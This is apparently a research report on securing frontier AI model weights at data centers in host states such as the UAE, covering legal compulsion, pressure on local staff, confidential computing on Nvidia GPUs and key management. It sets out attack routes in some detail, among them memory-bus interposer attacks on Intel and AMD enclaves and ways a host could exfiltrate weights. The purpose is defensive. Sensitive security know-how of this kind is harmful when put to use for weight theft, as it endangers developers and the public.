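The UAE's response to the strikes would change much of this. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing six people familiar with the matter, that officials wanted to replace most of the planned 5-gigawatt campus with a network of data centers across the country. They were considering underground halls, and rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The plans also included blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion.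 G42 said work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

The first phase is to stay where it is, with some added protection. Its location is publicly known. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that purported to show the site, and two people confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been a target. The troops might deter a host from seizing the building, but their presence also draws missile attacks to the area.

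Spreading a cluster across several sites makes it harder to knock out everything at once, but it can slow large training runs. Every site also needs its own grid connection, generators and cooling, as The National points out, along with its own guards, shielding and alarm response. If five sites each need 20 people with top clearances on duty, that takes 100 people at any moment, plus more to cover shifts and leave. Models would have to travel between the sites on encrypted drives, over the host's roads.

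Building underground would help protect the data center against drones, and the rock would probably weaken emissions and keep eavesdroppers away from the walls. But an underground site depends on a few entrances, air shafts and cable ducts, and whoever controls them can seal it off. The host would most likely also excavate the site, so the developer would need its own shielded rooms inside the rock, built by crews it trusts.

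Air defenses involve a similar trade-off. The developer cannot operate missile interceptors or jammers itself, so the host's soldiers would be stationed close to the building with sensitive radio equipment. The cheaper parts of perimeter security are easier for a developer to control. Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million a site, and advanced security up to 5 percent of construction costs, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. Brookings warns that even costly hardening may not reliably protect the power equipment a site depends on, much of which would stand outside the developer's fence.

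## Police powers, compelled access and local staff

The host state can lawfully enter a data center, question its staff and copy its records, while a spy would have to break local law to do the same. Brookings warns that governments may have the power to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, but it has not yet mapped how these powers differ between countries.

At an offshore site, two governments can give orders to the same company. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, distinguish territorial jurisdiction, which the host claims over anything on its soil, from nationality jurisdiction, which the home country claims over its citizens and companies wherever they are. In their sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operate 48 percent by investment value, which gives Washington a legal claim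 over those projects. They caution that a claim doesn't amount to control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates. If the orders conflict, Washington can fine the company, but the host can arrest its on-site technicians.

### Entry and seizure in the Gulf

Police in the UAE could enter a data center under ordinary law. To search a suspect's home, they need a prosecutor's written permission but not a judge's, and they need no permission if they come upon a crime in progress. A company's premises are unlikely to have more protection than a home. The financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own civil and commercial law, but federal criminal law still applies there, so registering the site in one of them would not keep the police out.

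The state can also take the building. Article 21 of the UAE constitution protects private property but allows expropriation for the public benefit in return for just compensation, and Saudi Arabia's Basic Law has a similar provision. Compensation makes up for a lost building much better than for copied weights, because no payment can make a model secret again. These protections may lapse in an emergency, since the UAE government may suspend parts of the constitution under martial law and the Saudi king may take urgent measures when danger threatens the kingdom.

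Telling Washington about any of this could be a crime. In the Gulf, the ban on disclosure would probably come from broad state secrets laws, and a developer might learn how far they reach only when a prosecutor applied them. Britain's ban is easier to study because it is in a detailed public statute and Apple has spent almost two years fighting an order made under it.

### Britain's order to Apple

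Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, an order to build and maintain the means of complying with later warrants. The legal definition of an operator is broad, so a company that offers an AI service in Britain would probably count as one. The Home Secretary must first consult the company, weigh cost and feasibility, and get a judicial commissioner's approval. The company must then comply, and neither it nor its employees may disclose the notice's existence without permission. Read literally, this rule could stop a British subsidiary from telling its American parent. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews or extends it.

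In January 2025, the government gave Apple such a notice about iCloud, which stores customers' backups. The order covered users worldwide and required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable," according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. Apple offered an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that prevented even Apple from reading most of a customer's iCloud data. In February it withdrew the option from Britain, and then it challenged the notice in court. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected this in April 2025. Five members of the US Congress, from both parties, had written to the tribunal in favor of open proceedings.

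American pressure narrowed the order but did not end it. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The government issued a new order in September that covered only British users, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim in October, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. On November 19, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, although the Home Secretary had argued that doing so would damage national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. A trial is likely in the first half of 2027, and until then the encryption option remains unavailable in Britain, according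 to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

The secrecy rules also affected what the American government could learn. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quotes a letter from two American lawmakers, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. If that is right, an ally decided which parts of the US government could hear about an order to an American company.

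The order was about customers' data, and no government is publicly known to have used such a power to demand a model's weights. British law could probably be interpreted to allow it. Warrants for "equipment interference," the legal term for state hacking, can cover any information on a machine, which in principle includes weights. The government can also issue national security notices, which Privacy International (2023) notes can require an operator to help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively," but not if the main purpose is to do something that requires a warrant.

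In Britain, a company at least gets warning and can complain to a court. Apple sued, newspapers reported the order, and judges twice ruled against the government on secrecy. A developer in Abu Dhabi cannot count on the same warning, legal recourse or publicity.

### What a company can read and what it cannot

An order to hand over data works immediately if the company can read the data. Under iCloud's standard setting, Apple keeps the encryption keys and can answer a valid legal request, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. With Advanced Data Protection switched on, Apple cannot read most of the account, so a warrant gets the police very little. The government then has to order the company to change its product so that the company can read the data in future. This takes time and engineers, and the company can avoid it by withdrawing the product, as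 Apple did with Advanced Data Protection.

An operator that receives a British hacking warrant only has to take steps that are reasonably practicable. But if it was already under a capability notice, these include every step that would have been practicable had it obeyed the notice, according to the text of the law reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. A company therefore can't ignore the notice and later claim it is unable to help. A notice can require an operator to remove encryption that it applied itself, which could include an AI developer's encryption of its own weights.

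Storing keys outside the host country helps a developer only if nobody inside it has the authority to retrieve them. Police can seize a key from a local office, and they can order an employee to fetch one from a server in California if his login allows it. American prosecutors tried something similar in 2013, when they served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought the warrant until Congress changed the law in 2018 to cover data under a company's control wherever the company keeps it.

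If nobody in the host country holds the keys, the host's order is limited by how far its courts can reach abroad. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets British courts enforce the duty to help with a hacking warrant only against someone in the United Kingdom. They can enforce a capability notice against a company abroad only if the notice relates to interception or communications records. On a plain reading, a British court could not force an American parent company to give up its keys for a hacking warrant, and the British subsidiary could truthfully say it had none. This is the strongest legal argument for keeping keys outside the host country.

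A host government that can't get the keys can threaten to close the service instead. In August 2010, the UAE's telecommunications regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email and messaging from October, complaining that the data went straight to servers abroad, where a foreign company managed it. BlackBerry's maker replied that it had no master key to its corporate customers' messages. Three days before the deadline, the regulator declared the service compliant, without publishing the terms. A host government could similarly require keys to be held locally as a condition of a data center's operating license, so the developer would do well to settle this before construction, while it can still build elsewhere.

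The legal argument is also weaker for weights than for backups, because a customer's own phone decrypts a protected backup, while the chips at the site must decrypt the weights whenever the model runs. Without demanding the keys, the host government could order the local operator to load altered software that copies the weights after decryption. Keeping the keys abroad protects against this only if the hardware can prove which software is running before the developer releases a key, and if the host government can't break into the chips.

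Courts can also forbid deletion. Most legal systems punish people who destroy evidence the police are looking for, so a guard who erases the weights during a search risks prison. It is safer for someone in the home country to withdraw the decryption key, or for the key to expire unless that person renews it.

### Pressure on local staff

When a company can't comply with an order, the police may arrest its employees. In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not handed over messages that it said it could not read. A judge freed him the next day. The arrest of a data center technician would have attracted much less attention.

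Most "local" staff in the UAE would be foreigners, since about nine in ten residents are. Their right to live in the country usually depends on a job or a sponsor. An Indian electrician who loses his permit has to leave, along with the family he sponsors, and an official can remind him of that without making an explicit threat. Emirati employees can't be deported in the same way, but the state can put pressure on them through their parents, careers and family businesses.

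The host would want different things from different workers. Guards know the patrol routes and are the first to see an alarm, so a guard who looks away for ten minutes may be more useful to the host than one who steals something. Electricians rarely need to enter the computer halls, but they can fit a sensor to a power cable or schedule an outage for a night that suits the host. Technicians handle the servers and could swap a part or carry out a drive. The developer knows least about the outside contractors who service the cooling or the sprinklers.

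A host can also work through a supplier without approaching any individual. In 2009, the Emirati telecom company Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers what it described as a performance upgrade. The phone's maker said the upgrade was surveillance software that it had not authorized.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes vetting and reporting rules meant to catch compromised employees. Middle-tier staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The next tier must also give notice of travel, and the top tier must accept restrictions that continue after employment ends. These rules are designed for threats from foreign governments. An Emirati technician's cousin in the interior ministry would not count as a foreign contact, even though the developer may need to know about him.

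Checking what an employee discloses is also hard. The draft relies on sources that a private company can lawfully consult. In Abu Dhabi, the police issue criminal-record certificates, and they could give a clean one to their own informant. Many of the Indian electrician's records are in India, under another government's control. Former colleagues may not want to discuss an employee's dealings with the local security services when they depend on the same government for their permits.

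An employee whom UAE officials have approached may fear being detained if he tells his employer. According to Human Rights Watch, a 2003 law lets the head of the country's state security agency detain someone for up to 106 days, on grounds that include activities deemed harmful to the economy. The developer could encourage employees to report approaches by promising to move them and their families abroad, but the border police could still stop them at the airport.

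A better protection is to limit what local staff can give away. For the most sensitive operations, Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can act alone. The host country can detain both if they live in Abu Dhabi, but if one works in California, it could arrest everyone at the site and still lack half the secret.

### Flying everyone in

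The developer could instead bring in all the staff who work inside the fence. The table estimates the staff and cost this would require, based on guesses at the number of posts. Each post runs around the clock in two 12-hour shifts, and workers spend half the year at home, so each post needs four employees. The estimate assumes that each employee costs $400,000 a year, including housing and flights. It compares the total with the cost of the computing, assumed to be $30 billion per gigawatt over five years.

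| | 200 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and alarm response | 20 posts | 40 posts |
| Server and network technicians | 10 posts | 40 posts |
| Power and cooling engineers | 10 posts | 30 posts |
| Escorts, inspectors and supervisors | 10 posts | 20 posts |
| People in the country at any time | 100 | 260 |
| Total employees | 200 | 520 |
| Cost per year | $80 million | $208 million |
| Share of the yearly cost of computing | 7% | 3.5% |

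A developer with the budget for the chips can also afford these people. Finding them is likely to be harder, because they need technical skills, a clean background and a willingness to spend half the year in a guarded compound. If all 520 held the draft's top clearance, about nine would need rescreening each week under its 13-month cycle.

Flown-in staff are easier to vet than local staff, and the host government has no hold over their families. But they still need visas, and the police can arrest them. In May 2018, officers at Dubai airport detained Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student leaving after a research trip. That November, a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the UAE's president pardoned him days later, after British protests. He had spent about six months in custody, even though Britain is a close partner of the UAE. A host government would gain far more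 from detaining an engineer who knows how a site's alarms work.

American prosecutors can charge an American who steals trade secrets abroad, as they charged the former intelligence operatives who had worked for Project Raven. They would find it much harder to prosecute a local technician who never leaves the Gulf, particularly since the United States had no extradition treaty with the UAE as of 2025. An American tempted by a bribe therefore has more to fear than a local colleague whom the host has promised to protect.

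### When the police answer to the thief

If a thief works for the host state, the police who answer the alarm can help him. They may order the guards outside and seal the building, leaving the state's officers alone with the machines. They can take the recordings as evidence, and the prosecutor can decide that no crime occurred.

Armed guards may be entitled to stop a burglar, but they commit a crime if they resist a police officer with a warrant, and they may have no way of telling whether the warrant is a pretext. The draft standard's 5-minute response time therefore protects the site much better from criminals and foreign agents than from the host government. A developer could have its staff film and accompany every official who enters the building, but only as long as the officials allow it.

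The developer still controls only what is outside the country. It can watch the site from home, but the video link could also be used to steal the weights. If a gigawatt site has 500 cameras that each send 2 megabits per second, the link carries a gigabit per second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. The cameras would need a network with no connection to the computers. A much slower link could carry just the alarm signals and a digital fingerprint of each minute of video, a short code that changes if anyone edits the recording. At 256 bits per fingerprint, 500 cameras would need only about 2 kilobits per second. The host could still destroy the recordings, but it could not replace them with false ones undetected.

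The host can also cut this link, so the developer has to treat a lost signal as an alarm and withdraw the keys. A lost day at a gigawatt site costs $16 million, so a false alarm lasting an hour wastes about $700,000. The developer could tolerate a few of these a year, but if the host interrupted the link every week, the developer might start waiting longer before reacting.

Recordings preserved abroad can help the home government decide whom to blame if the weights are taken, though they can't recover them. They also give the host government more reason not to take the weights, but how much more depends on diplomacy. In Apple's case, American pressure got Britain to limit its demand to British users within about eight months, but Apple knew about the order because the British government had to serve it on the company. If a host government secretly stole the weights with the help of a frightened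 technician, Washington might have nothing to protest until a copy of the model appeared elsewhere.

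## How confidential computing withholds weights from whoever runs the building

In May 2024, Microsoft was investing $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati company now building Stargate UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the deal could later involve sending model weights abroad. At the time, nobody could keep weights encrypted while a chip was using them, and Smith estimated that promising methods were at least a year away, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. As an alternative, Microsoft considered walling off the machines that held the weights.

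Weights can't yet stay encrypted while in use, because the processor has to multiply the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, is not mature enough for AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But developers can keep weights encrypted on the drives, on the cables and in the server's ordinary memory, and decrypt them only in a protected part of a processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Whoever runs the building can switch the machine off, but can't read what is in the TEE without breaking the hardware or finding a flaw in it.

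### One loading of a model

Suppose a developer in California wants to run a model in Abu Dhabi. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the site and keeps the key on a server in California. The local operator can store and copy the encrypted files but cannot read them.

The GPU first has to start up in a known state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 does this, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, because Nvidia has published few details. Code fixed in the chip at manufacture checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. Each approved piece then checks the next, and the chip records a hash, a short fingerprint, of what it has loaded. The developer has to trust that Nvidia designed these checks well and has kept its signing keys secret. It also has to trust the factory,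 which burns a unique secret identity key into every chip.

The H100 can't protect a model by itself. It needs an Intel or AMD CPU that runs a confidential virtual machine, an isolated computer within the server whose memory the CPU encrypts. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU also has a firewall against the rest of the server. To test it, Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million addresses in the GPU's control registers. Nearly 8 percent returned values in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 addresses are for.

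At this step the developer has to trust the CPU maker as well as Nvidia. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too, and researchers have found flaws in the protections both Intel and AMD provide for virtual machines.

The next step is attestation, in which the GPU signs a report with 64 records of the firmware and settings it is running. Software in the virtual machine traces the signature through a chain of certificates to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that Nvidia supplies. The CPU signs a similar statement about the virtual machine, including the software that checked the GPU's report. The developer relies on Nvidia to list only sound firmware and to revoke stolen identities quickly.

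The attestation report that Gu and colleagues describe does not include the chip's location. A server moved to a laboratory across town would probably pass the same checks. The developer can keep a list of the chips it installed and refuse all others, but it still needs guards, seals or cameras to know whether a listed chip has moved.

The virtual machine then sends the signed statement to the key server in California, along with a new public key made for this exchange. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server verifies the statement, encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it back. The operator in Abu Dhabi can relay these messages, but only the virtual machine can decrypt the reply.

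This step depends on trusting the people who run the key server and anyone who can change its rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account and grants himself permission to decrypt the weights. The company that hosts the site shouldn't run the key server, since it could bypass the rules. The rules also need regular updates, because if the server still accepts an old program with a known flaw, a thief can load that version and exploit the flaw.

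Once the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and passes them through memory the operator can see. The GPU decrypts them into its own protected memory. This requires the developer to trust the program in the virtual machine, which could leak the weights accidentally or deliberately.

If the host state orders the local operator to load altered software, the altered program has a different hash and the key server refuses it. The developer only has to make sure that the approved program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that produces an identical program each time, so that several parties can build it separately and compare their copies. Emirati agencies that use the model would have their own reason to inspect the program, because it also handles their data.

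A large model needs many GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results, so the links between them need encryption too. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100, provide it. Encrypted links also make it harder to profit from an implant that someone adds to a cable or circuit board in customs, because it would pick up only encrypted traffic. (It might still pick up emissions.)

Software on the operator's side controls the switches between the GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a customer can't verify this software or the routes it sets. An operator who rerouted the traffic should not be able to read it as long as the encryption works, but the customer could not detect the rerouting through attestation. Traffic between servers travels over a separate network and needs its own encryption, in software or in the network cards.

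### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The table compares it with the two generations that followed.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Probably the same, though sources disagree | Nvidia's list of encrypted parts names links, not memory |
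| Links between GPUs | Treated as private because one customer gets the whole group | Encrypted, for groups of up to 8 GPUs in the tested servers | Encrypted across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Data encrypted and passed through shared memory | The same in the tested servers | Encrypted directly |
| Dependence on the CPU | Needs a TEE on the CPU | Needs a TEE on the CPU, which Nvidia's Grace CPU lacks | Uses a TEE on Nvidia's own Vera CPU |
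| Main evidence | Security study by IBM Research and Ohio State University | Speed tests by companies that work on confidential computing | Nvidia's description |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but it measured only speed and assumed the security. Yin and Wang write that the chip protects its memory with a firewall and does not encrypt it. In their tests, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications that stayed entirely on the GPU took only 0.1 percent longer in confidential mode. That is consistent with unencrypted memory, although fast encryption hardware could also explain such a small difference.

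A firewall stops other software from reading the memory, but it doesn't stop someone who attaches a probe to the memory. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to do this. The work is difficult and may destroy the chip, but a host state that had seized a site would have thousands of chips to practice on.

The CPU column may matter more for planning, because Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks use its own Grace CPU. Nvidia lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. The Blackwell servers in both speed tests had Intel CPUs. If the first phase of Stargate UAE consists of Grace Blackwell racks, its operators apparently couldn't add confidential computing later without replacing the racks.

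The draft SL5 standard calls for AI chips that can shut out the rest of the server without help from the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on a trusted execution environment on the CPU. Vera Rubin puts the CPU and the GPUs in one protected environment, so it still seems to rely on the CPU, though the developer would no longer have to trust a second chip maker. The draft points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that keeps the CPU out of the trusted parts. Thiergart and colleagues expect chip makers to need years to develop such features.

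The draft also notes that current chips can verify that each software operation is approved, but don't stop someone from combining approved operations to send the weights out. One remedy is to merge the operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks anything. A developer could do this without Nvidia's help, but it would complicate the developer's software.

Vera Rubin's biggest improvement is to the links. VentureBeat called it the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack, and Nvidia says it is in full production. It does not yet appear to have an independent security study like the one on the H100. Even for the H100, Gu and colleagues could not assess one of the six data routes between CPU and GPU because its software is secret. On other routes, they found leaks of control data, such as command status, and timing differences that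 could reveal transfer size. They did not report recovering any weights.

### What the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design assumes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the trusted execution environment. It also treats the model's owner, its users and the company that runs the servers as potential attackers of one another. These assumptions fairly accurately describe a host state that has taken over the local operator. They are more demanding than those of an ordinary data center, where the customer trusts the operator's administrators.

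The design doesn't cover everything a host state could do. It deals only with running a model, not with training or backups, and it doesn't cover the links between AI chips. Physical attacks, such as chilling memory chips so that they keep their contents after the power goes off, are among the risks it leaves to the underlying hardware. According to the design, some of these hardware risks may fall outside the threat model.

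Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose goal is to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack." A thief who wants customer records may give up once an attack costs more than the records are worth. An SL5 attacker may spend up to $1 billion, so protection that meets that goal for customer records could be far too weak for frontier weights.

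For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires trusted execution environments (TEEs) that are protected against physical attacks, which researchers have used to break commercial TEEs. RAND also wants the encryption key to be generated and stored within the TEE, and auditors to check the code that runs there.

Other risks in the guide come from mistakes by the people who build the system. They might leave the program in a debugging mode that lets outsiders watch it, or let hackers into the computers where engineers write and build it. These risks are the same in Texas and Abu Dhabi, and a developer can reduce them at home. Hardware flaws are harder to deal with, because the developer depends on chip makers to fix them while the host has physical possession of the machines.

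### What it costs in speed

A developer would be reluctant to use this protection if it wasted much of an expensive data center's capacity. Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mostly on how often data moves between the CPU and the GPU.

| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping several models in and out of memory (2025) | One H100 | 31–41% |
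| Generating text, default settings (2026) | One Blackwell B300 | 13–27% |
| Generating text, one setting changed (2026) | One Blackwell B300 | 9% |
| Generating text, tuned software (2026) | Four to eight Blackwell B200s | 1.5–3.6% |
| Training (2026) | Eight Blackwell B200s | 10–13% |

The first row comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, in which Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, so turning it on cut throughput by 31 to 41 percent. They attribute most of the loss to encrypting and decrypting models as they load. A site that keeps one model in memory for days would avoid most of it.

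Confidential mode barely slows the calculations. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, because confidential mode encrypts the channel that carries it. Software that sends hundreds of small commands for every word loses a lot of time, but bundling them into one command avoids most of the loss. With unsuitable software or settings, losses reached 30 to 40 percent. Training is slower because the GPUs exchange much more data with one another and have to encrypt all of it.

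Yin and Wang traced much of the B300's slowdown to a default setting that tries to do several transfers at once, which confidential mode doesn't allow. With the setting off on both machines, the protected one was only about 1 percent slower than the unprotected one. It was still 9 percent slower than an unprotected machine at its best, the fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to turn the protection on.

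A gigawatt site uses about $6 billion of computing a year, so a 3 percent loss wastes about $180 million, slightly less than the estimated $208 million a year for flying in all the staff inside the fence. A 13 percent loss on a site used only for training would cost $780 million a year, or about $3.9 billion over the chips' five-year life. A developer might accept that loss for its most valuable model and turn the protection off for weaker ones.

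These figures may be optimistic. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, another confidential computing company, so both teams have an interest in reporting low numbers. Yin and Wang ran many of their tests only once. Neither team measured a model spread over several servers, which is how a developer might run its largest models.

### Who uses it

Confidential computing is now an ordinary commercial product. Google Cloud supports H100 chips in confidential virtual machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting Nvidia's version, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include Oracle or G42, two of the companies behind Stargate UAE.

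Apple, Google and Meta run AI services in trusted execution environments, mainly to keep users' messages private from the company. Google has also offered its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centers with confidential computing. This is the closest precedent for an offshore site, because it puts a leading model's weights in a building that someone else controls. It shows that Google accepts the risk for those models and customers, but not that the protection would hold against a state. No developer appears to have announced that it protects frontier weights at a Gulf site this way.

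### What the home country can and cannot do with the key

As long as the key server is in the home country, nobody abroad can load the model unless that server releases the key. The GPUs need the key from California again whenever their memory is cleared, so a host state that cuts the power can't restart the model by itself. A server that has crashed, been repaired or arrived as a replacement also needs the key before it can run the model.

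The key server can't remove weights that are already in memory. If soldiers seize the building while the model is in use, refusing further keys won't immediately stop the machines, which can keep running the model for the new occupants. A host that wanted to extract the weights would keep the power on and attack the chips while they were operating.

The developer could write the program so that it erases the weights unless it receives a fresh approval from home every hour. The host could then use a captured model for at most an hour, provided the host can't slow down the program's clock. But this limit works only while the program runs as designed, and a thief who had already broken into the protected memory could copy the weights before they were erased.

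Frequent reloading would take little time with good software. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 63-gigabyte model onto one B300 GPU from 287 seconds to about 8. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would pass through a single GPU's connection in a little over two minutes, compared with about 75 minutes using the default method. Splitting the model among several GPUs would be faster.

Deciding when to approve a request is harder. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when someone needs to load the weights. At the replacement rate assumed earlier for a gigawatt site, about 17 new servers would need the key each day, so a person could review every request. After a power cut, up to 125,000 servers might request the key at once. Someone in California would then have to judge whether the outage was an accident, while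 each lost day cost $16 million.

The key server also needs a connection to the site. The developer could probably place it in a California facility on the same SL5 network. A 256-bit key would fit within the tightest data limit. The draft standard requires traffic between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether several such devices in a row can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state. The host could cut the cable, which would stop the site from restarting but wouldn't expose the weights.

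The H100's attestation checks also need a connection to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says that attestation on Vera Rubin can instead use stored results or run with no outside connection. The site might then keep accepting a chip after Nvidia had revoked its certificate, until someone brought in an updated revocation list.

RAND's requirement to generate and store keys within the TEE favors the opposite arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it to mean that the key server should run inside the TEE at the site, where even the developer's staff can't take the key. The site could then reload the model without requesting the key from California. But with current technology, the server may have to hold the key in memory, so the host could destroy it by cutting the power. The developer would then have to send the weights again, probably on a drive through customs.

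Encrypting the weights twice might prevent either an insider in California or the operator in Abu Dhabi from decrypting them alone. One key would stay in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the other would be sent from California each time the weights were loaded. A power cut could still destroy the key in the TEE.

Withholding the key protects the files on the drives only as long as the key stays secret and the encryption remains unbroken. A host could copy the encrypted weights today and store them for years, in case it later steals the key or a quantum computer can break part of the system that protects the key. Changing the key afterward would not protect the old copy. The developer should therefore use a different key for each site and destroy it when it retires the model there.

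## Physical attacks on confidential computing, and what tamper protection adds

Confidential computing hides weights from a site's operator only if nobody tampers with the processors. The protection offered by Intel and AMD, which make most server processors, does not cover physical attacks. Both companies assume that the data center's operator keeps intruders away from the machines. That assumption is reasonable in Texas but less so at an offshore site, where an intruder may work for the government that controls the local police.

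By their makers' account, the server processors sold today therefore fall short of the resistance to physical attack that RAND requires for SL4 and SL5.

### Five attacks on server memory

A server's main memory sits on modules plugged into slots near the processor. The processor encrypts what it stores there, so someone who reads a module sees only scrambled data. Attackers can still learn a lot by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot to record or interfere with the traffic.

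*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) described an early version that revealed which memory addresses a program used but not what they contained. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *Poster: TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Companies that relied on these processors could therefore argue that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory, but five attacks since 2024 have made that argument hard to defend.

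Of the technologies in the table, Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Target | Access and cost | What the researchers obtained | Makers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module, about $10 | Access to protected memory and false attestations | Updates that check the memory at start-up |
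| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Interposer, under $50 | Control of SGX memory; a compromised AMD virtual machine that passed as genuine | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Interposer and second-hand equipment, under $1,000 | An attestation key | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer and second-hand equipment, under $1,000 | An attestation key from Intel; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine | Outside the threat model |
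| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer, under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines and false attestations; less on AMD | Outside the threat model |

BadRAM made a memory module report false information about itself when the server started. Two addresses then led to the same location, and an attacker could reach protected data through the wrong one. The chip makers responded with stricter start-up checks, according to HEAL Security's *New Battering RAM Attack Bypasses Latest Defenses*. Battering RAM's interposer passes those checks by behaving normally at first. It redirects addresses only after someone flips a switch, its designers told The Hacker News (2025). Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven, whose team worked on both attacks, said that even the most advanced confidential computing remains vulnerable to someone with limited physical access to a server's motherboard.

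WireTap is a passive attack. Its interposer reads memory traffic, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* explains. The researchers obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang and colleagues then extended the method to DDR5. They built their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with outdated analyzers. The Intel machine they attacked had the top rating for security updates.

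Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory, which a careful operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers also published the design and code.

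Physical access to a server is usually not enough to defeat confidential computing. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and so does DDRop. A burglar would therefore need a hacker to take over the operating system. A host state that had taken over the local operator would already have both kinds of access.

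### Why updates do not fix it

These attacks are possible partly because the memory encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. An observer can't read the text, but can recognize repetitions and match them to known data. When a program uses a secret key of its own, the repetitions can reveal that key piece by piece.

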